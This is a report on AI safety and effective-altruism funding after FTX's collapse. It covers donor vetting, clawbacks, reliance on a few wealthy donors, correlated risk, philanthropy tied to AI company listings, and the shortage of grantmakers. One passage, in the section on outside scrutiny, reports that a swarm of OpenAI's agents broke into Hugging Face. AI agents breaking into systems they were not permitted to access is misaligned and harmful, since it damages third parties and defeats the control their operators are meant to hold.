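| Conflict-of-interest reporting | A clear flag for Beckstead and MacAskill |
| Independent projects | No flag, but less damage to other projects |

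The background check would have been the weakest defence because EV's screening tool, World-Check One, relies mainly on existing legal cases and reports of misconduct. Both the press reports of the 2018 allegations and the criminal charges came after FTX failed. It is harder to say whether looking into Bankman-Fried's character would have helped. The two trustees who had heard the complaints had conflicts of interest that should have kept them out of the decision, so EV would have needed to question them as witnesses. The other trustees might well have taken the money anyway, since several former critics of Bankman-Fried were by then friendly to him.

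Board turnover does not fit in the table, since new trustees could have been either more or less careful than the old ones. It is also doubtful evidence of reform, because trustees left for different reasons. Kagan disagreed with how EV and EA leaders had handled FTX, while others left because of exhaustion, recusals or a misconduct claim unrelated to FTX.

Few other EA or AI safety organisations seem to have published such detailed donor policies. Robinson expected EV's former projects to adapt its rules, so standards will probably vary more than they did when all the projects were in one charity.

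### Paying someone to investigate

Under EV's reforms, nobody is assigned to question a donor's former colleagues, and nobody had that job before the collapse either. A commenter who had worked in a group on EA reform doubted that any EA organisation outside FTX would have taken responsibility for spending even $60,000 on investigating the company. That is less than a tenth of the Mintz bill. He said that Open Philanthropy did not see the task as its own and that CEA was taking FTX's money. He guessed that nobody had spent that much on investigating Moskovitz either.

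An investigator hired in early 2022 would probably not have seen FTX's bank accounts, but could have spoken to people who had left Alameda. One early employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement discouraged people who wanted to work in it from speaking out, which suggests that confidential interviews would have had some value. Even without exposing the fraud, such interviews might have persuaded charities to keep more distance from him or to ask for a real audit.

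Young wants to pay for "semi adversarial" investigations of today's funders, including Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, and has invited investigative journalists to apply to Lightcone Commons for money. He also asks whether anyone would listen if the findings were unwelcome. Chen replied in favour of an "AI safety court" that would rule on allegations and publish its reasoning. Both the investigators and the court would need money that the people under investigation could not withdraw, but the commenter from the reform group thought the movement had few strong sources of funding apart from Open Philanthropy.

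## Dependence on a few large donors, then and now

The Future Fund's closure hurt people who had no part in choosing its donor. Some of EV's projects had already spent money that FTX had only promised. AI Impacts had to look for someone to pay for its survey. The blogger Elizabeth knows a woman who quit her job and moved to another country because she assumed the funding would continue. Elizabeth lost much less because she was a freelancer with savings and could drop her project as soon as the rumours started.

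Open Philanthropy was the obvious alternative for grantees left without funding. It had no money in FTX, but its capital had also fallen that year, partly because shares in Meta, which Moskovitz co-founded as Facebook, had dropped. Within days it paused most new longtermist commitments while it decided how much to raise its standard for funding projects. It expected the pause to last about a month, during which it kept its existing commitments and still made some urgent grants.

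Readers of the announcement disagreed about how much to rescue. One wanted Open Philanthropy to spend considerably more for about a year. Another argued that each dollar should now achieve an unusual amount, since the talent, ideas and vetting were still there. A third thought that the weakest projects did not deserve a rescue just because FTX had funded them, and suggested three months of funding to help people move on. Open Philanthropy later recommended $753,162 to help individual Future Fund grantees change careers. That figure excludes its grants to organisations, which it lists separately.

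### Clawbacks

Grantees who had already received their money faced a clawback, in which a bankrupt company's estate recovers money the company paid out before it failed. The estate has to divide the company's assets among its creditors, and a donation leaves the company with nothing those creditors can sell. US law therefore lets an estate reclaim gifts if the company was insolvent when it made them or meant to defraud its creditors. A charity may have to return the money even if it knew nothing about this and has already spent the money on good work.

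When a donor goes bankrupt, its most recent gifts are the easiest to reclaim. Federal bankruptcy law can cover gifts made up to two years before the filing, and state laws can extend that to about four. It is also easier to show that a company was insolvent shortly before it collapsed than several years earlier. The Future Fund made all its grants in 2022, well within these periods. FTX's bankruptcy estate had until November 2024, two years after the filing, to bring claims.

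EV paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. It kept the money from 2018 and 2019, about a tenth of the total. ARC had left most of its $1.25 million grant unspent. It believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and returned it in 2024, minus legal and administrative expenses.

Lightcone could not do the same. Oliver Habryka, who runs it, says it received about $4 million from FTX and had spent nearly all of it by the time FTX collapsed, mostly on shared offices and two online forums. It ran out of money in early 2023. Habryka asked Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy refused, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover existing bills. Lightcone then offered the estate about $700,000. According to Habryka, the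 estate rejected the offer without a counter-offer and sued. He said Lightcone would fight the suit, which also sought a $1 million deposit that he says Lightcone never owned. He had ignored some of the estate's messages in 2023 on his lawyers' advice, and later came to think this was a mistake.

Many people with small grants apparently never faced a claim. Elizabeth, who had about $6,000 left, received one email that looked like a scam and heard nothing more before the deadline. When she later tried to return the money, the estate did not reply for months, so she planned to give it to a food charity. One observer of the bankruptcy thought the estate's lawyers charged between $750 and $2,000 an hour, which means $6,000 would pay for three to eight hours of their work.

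The grantees in the worst position were therefore those that had received enough money to be worth suing and had already spent it. Habryka thinks that bankruptcy law treats nonprofits unfairly, and says that several judges have called for changes after ruling against nonprofits. A commenter who replied to him was less sure, because if the law protected charities from claims over recent gifts, the owner of a failing company could give its money away at the last minute instead of paying its creditors. The commenter added that Lightcone had at least got some useful work out of the money, while FTX's victims had got nothing. The commenter suggested giving large gifts strong protection only if the donor company had been fully audited, which would give charities a practical reason to ask for the outside assurance that nobody demanded from FTX.

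### The case for more donors and its price

A field with many independent donors could lose one without losing most of its money. Its members might also find it easier to criticise donors. A contributor to the forum discussion *The funding conversation we left unfinished* admitted that even after the crash he did not want to insult Bankman-Fried, in case he became influential again. Chen thinks AI safety funding is "way too centralized", which is one of his reasons for running Manifund.

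Very few people have both a large fortune and an interest in this work. Suppose a research group can raise $1 million from one donor and $100,000 from everybody else. If it capped each donor at a quarter of its budget, it could accept only about $33,000 of the million. AI safety would have grown very slowly under this rule. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, donors gave the whole field only about $9 million in 2017.

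Some of the field's best-known programmes also began with a bet by a single large funder. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, gives the example of MATS, a research training programme that was a side project when Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000 in 2019. Its first cohort had five fellows. It now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

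Saving much of the FTX money would have been another defence, but only a partial one. The contributor who felt reluctant to insult Bankman-Fried also thought that things might have gone quite differently if the movement had done so. But the estate could have reclaimed savings at least as easily as money already spent. Saving would have spared organisations like Lightcone a debt they could not pay, but they would still have needed reserves from other donors to keep their research going.

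### Donors who fail together

A group with several donors can be less safe than it looks if their fortunes fall together. Suppose a group gets half its budget from each of two donors, and each donor has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the group has a 1% chance (0.1 × 0.1) of losing both. If the donors always fail together, that chance is 10%, the same as the chance of losing a single donor.

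Most real cases lie between these extremes. If *p* is each donor's chance of failing and *r* is the correlation between the failures, the chance of losing both is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). With a correlation of 0.5, this is 5.5%. The average loss is a tenth of the budget in every case. A second donor only makes the group less likely to lose everything at once, especially when that donor's money comes from a different source.

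The assets behind the two largest longtermist funders were already partly correlated in 2022. Technology shares and cryptocurrencies fell in the same year, so Open Philanthropy had less to give just when FTX's grantees needed help. Todd (2024) warned in *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety* that a crash in AI shares could have similar effects on AI safety, though he hoped they would be milder. He noted that shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by 60% in 2022.

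### AI wealth as the new funding base

In January 2025 Todd estimated that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, supplied more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding. Its share has probably not fallen much since. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) that he expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures that year. Hazell expected the whole field to direct more than $1 billion, but didn't say how much more.

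Other large donors depend on some of the same companies. Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, were all early investors in Anthropic. Tallinn describes his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. Chen suspects that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends on AI.

Much more philanthropic money from AI may be coming. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated that stock listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that if donors spent a tenth of those assets each year, American giving would rise by about $40 billion a year, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. This money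 would go to every kind of cause, but AI safety would need only a fortieth of it to match what Good Ventures planned to spend on AI in 2026.

But 10% is a high payout rate. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy*, written by an adviser to donors, predicts that payouts will end up "closer to the floor than the ceiling". At 5%, the annual minimum for most private foundations in the US, Ransohoff's $370 billion would produce about $18.5 billion a year.

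Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) reported the listing alongside investors' fears of an AI bubble. AI shares had fallen sharply that autumn, and 24/7 Wall St. reported in December that an index of chip companies had lost about a quarter of its value over October and November. Anthropic's shares still closed their first day 17% above the offer price, while US indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

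Fortune reported in October 2026 that each of Anthropic's seven founders had pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but these pledges are not legally binding. Employees of a newly listed company also often face limits on selling or giving away shares for up to six months. Much of this money may therefore be unavailable for grants until spring 2027, and its value could change a good deal before then.

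### What a crash would do

In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose, say, 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, estimated the chance at 10%, and said their own guess would have been higher, if anything. These are quick guesses, but even a 10% chance would be a serious risk. An 80% fall would reduce Berger's $40 billion a year to about $8 billion, and would probably shrink the fortunes of the field's older donors too.

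Another commenter suggested that this might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be less valuable if AI crashed. That could be true if the technology itself stalled, since the field would have more time. But Chen gives the example of a government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a rival. The donors would then lose their money while AI kept advancing and safety research was still needed.

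A fall in share prices would still do less harm than FTX's failure in one respect, because nobody could normally reclaim grants already made by donors who had earned their money honestly and could pay their debts. Grantees would lose future income, but most would not also be sued over past grants.

### Paying for outside scrutiny

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two main outside groups to analyse the breach. One was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that had received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. Berger told Smith that this kind of expertise "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

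*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) argues that such scrutiny increasingly depends on the value of the companies being investigated. A crash in that value could cut outside investigators' budgets, and while the money lasts, they may hesitate to publish findings that would make their donors poorer. Nobody has shown that Redwood held anything back, but the incentive exists even if everyone involved is honest.

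Berger rejects the idea that Coefficient is "the Anthropic Foundation", and says it has less of a personal stake than others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. This answers the worry that it favours one of the two companies, but not the worry about depending on AI wealth in general. METR does not take Coefficient's money, according to Chen, but few organisations can afford to turn down the field's largest funder.

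Chen's attempted bet on Lightcone shows how donors' feelings could affect a group's funding. He says that Coefficient will not fund Lightcone, and that other major funders apparently will not either. He offered to stake $4,000 against $1,000 that Anthropic employees would give Lightcone more than $50,000 within a year of the listing. In a similar offer, he said he might lose if the employees found Lightcone too adversarial, Lightcone refused their money, or Anthropic collapsed.

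Anonymous giving makes such pressures harder to see. Chen worries about it because the public cannot hold donors to account without knowing who they are. He is unhappy that Manifund itself has not named the donors behind its past AI safety regranting. The public can see which regrantor chose a grant, but not always who funded it.

### New donors and too few grantmakers

Coefficient has made the clearest effort to bring in other donors. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that it directed more than $1 billion across all causes in 2025. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a philanthropy research centre, that over $200 million of that came from donors other than her and Moskovitz, so roughly four-fifths still came from the couple. By May 2026 Coefficient was also advising dozens of other AI safety donors, some with billions to give.

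More donors will not necessarily bring more independent judgement if they all take advice from the same people. Hazell, who worked at Coefficient until early 2026, estimated in March that only 30 to 60 people in the world were investigating and recommending AI safety grants full-time. He said he had low confidence in the estimate, which took him 20 minutes. Muehlhauser says grantmakers are so scarce that when Coefficient hires one fewer, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year.

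The blogger Scott Alexander found this hard to believe. He could immediately name five organisations that could use another $10 million well, and he pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away millions with temporary grantmakers who work for a month or two. Muehlhauser replied that some good organisations were waiting in Coefficient's queue, while others wanted money from elsewhere so that they would depend less on Coefficient. He added that money from other funders was scarcer than Coefficient's.

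The shortage is probably real, but most of the evidence comes from Coefficient and people close to it. Muehlhauser was recruiting when he described it. 80,000 Hours, which also urges people to become grantmakers, discloses that Coefficient is its main funder and the author's former employer. Another commenter on Muehlhauser's post estimated that there were only about 28 people working on AI safety per grantmaker, a number he thought one grantmaker could easily handle. A Coefficient employee replied that much of the work is bringing new people into the field, whom the ratio doesn't count.

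Coefficient Giving is trying to create more recipients as well as more grantmakers, and its *Project Tailwind* invites founders to start ambitious AI safety projects. This may help it spend its money, but the new organisations could easily start out dependent on one funder. Alternative sources of funding are much smaller. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a joint call with the funder Macroscopic Ventures in autumn 2026, offered about $10 million, or roughly 1% of what Good Ventures expected to spend on AI that year.

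With so much money and so few people to assess grants, funders may repeat some of the Future Fund's mistakes. Hazell said in June 2026 that AI safety funders were investigating grants less rigorously than they had a year earlier. In November Young wondered whether the field was "back in a period of freewheeling regranting much like 2022".

No large AI safety funder seems to have announced a reserve to keep funding grantees through a crash. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* describes an arrangement in which donors can join or leave at any time and commit nothing in advance. This makes donors easy to attract but gives grantees little assurance about next year's funding. Chen says Coefficient and other large funders have a lot of unspent money. That money could serve as an unplanned reserve, but only if the donors keep it in something other than AI shares.
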